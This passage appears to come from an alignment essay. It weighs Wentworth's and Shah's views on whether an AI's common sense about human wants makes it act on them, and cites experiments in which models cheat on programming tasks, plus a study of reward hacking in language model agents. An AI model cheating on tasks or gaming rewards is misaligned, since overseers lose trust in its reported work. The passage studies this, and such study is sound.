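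This evidence supports Wentworth's point that knowing what people want gives a system no reason to act on it. It doesn't refute Shah, who had listed using common sense as an unsolved problem. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Good behaviour can also be misleading, because *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that some apparently safe actions came from misunderstanding the task, not from concern for safety.

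None of these experiments tests Wentworth's harder cases, because everyone agrees about what the user wanted when a model cheats on a programming task. In the case of the person who gets drunk every weekend and regrets it every Monday, a model with excellent common sense could predict both the drinking and the regret, but it would still have to decide whether to help the person drink or help them stop.
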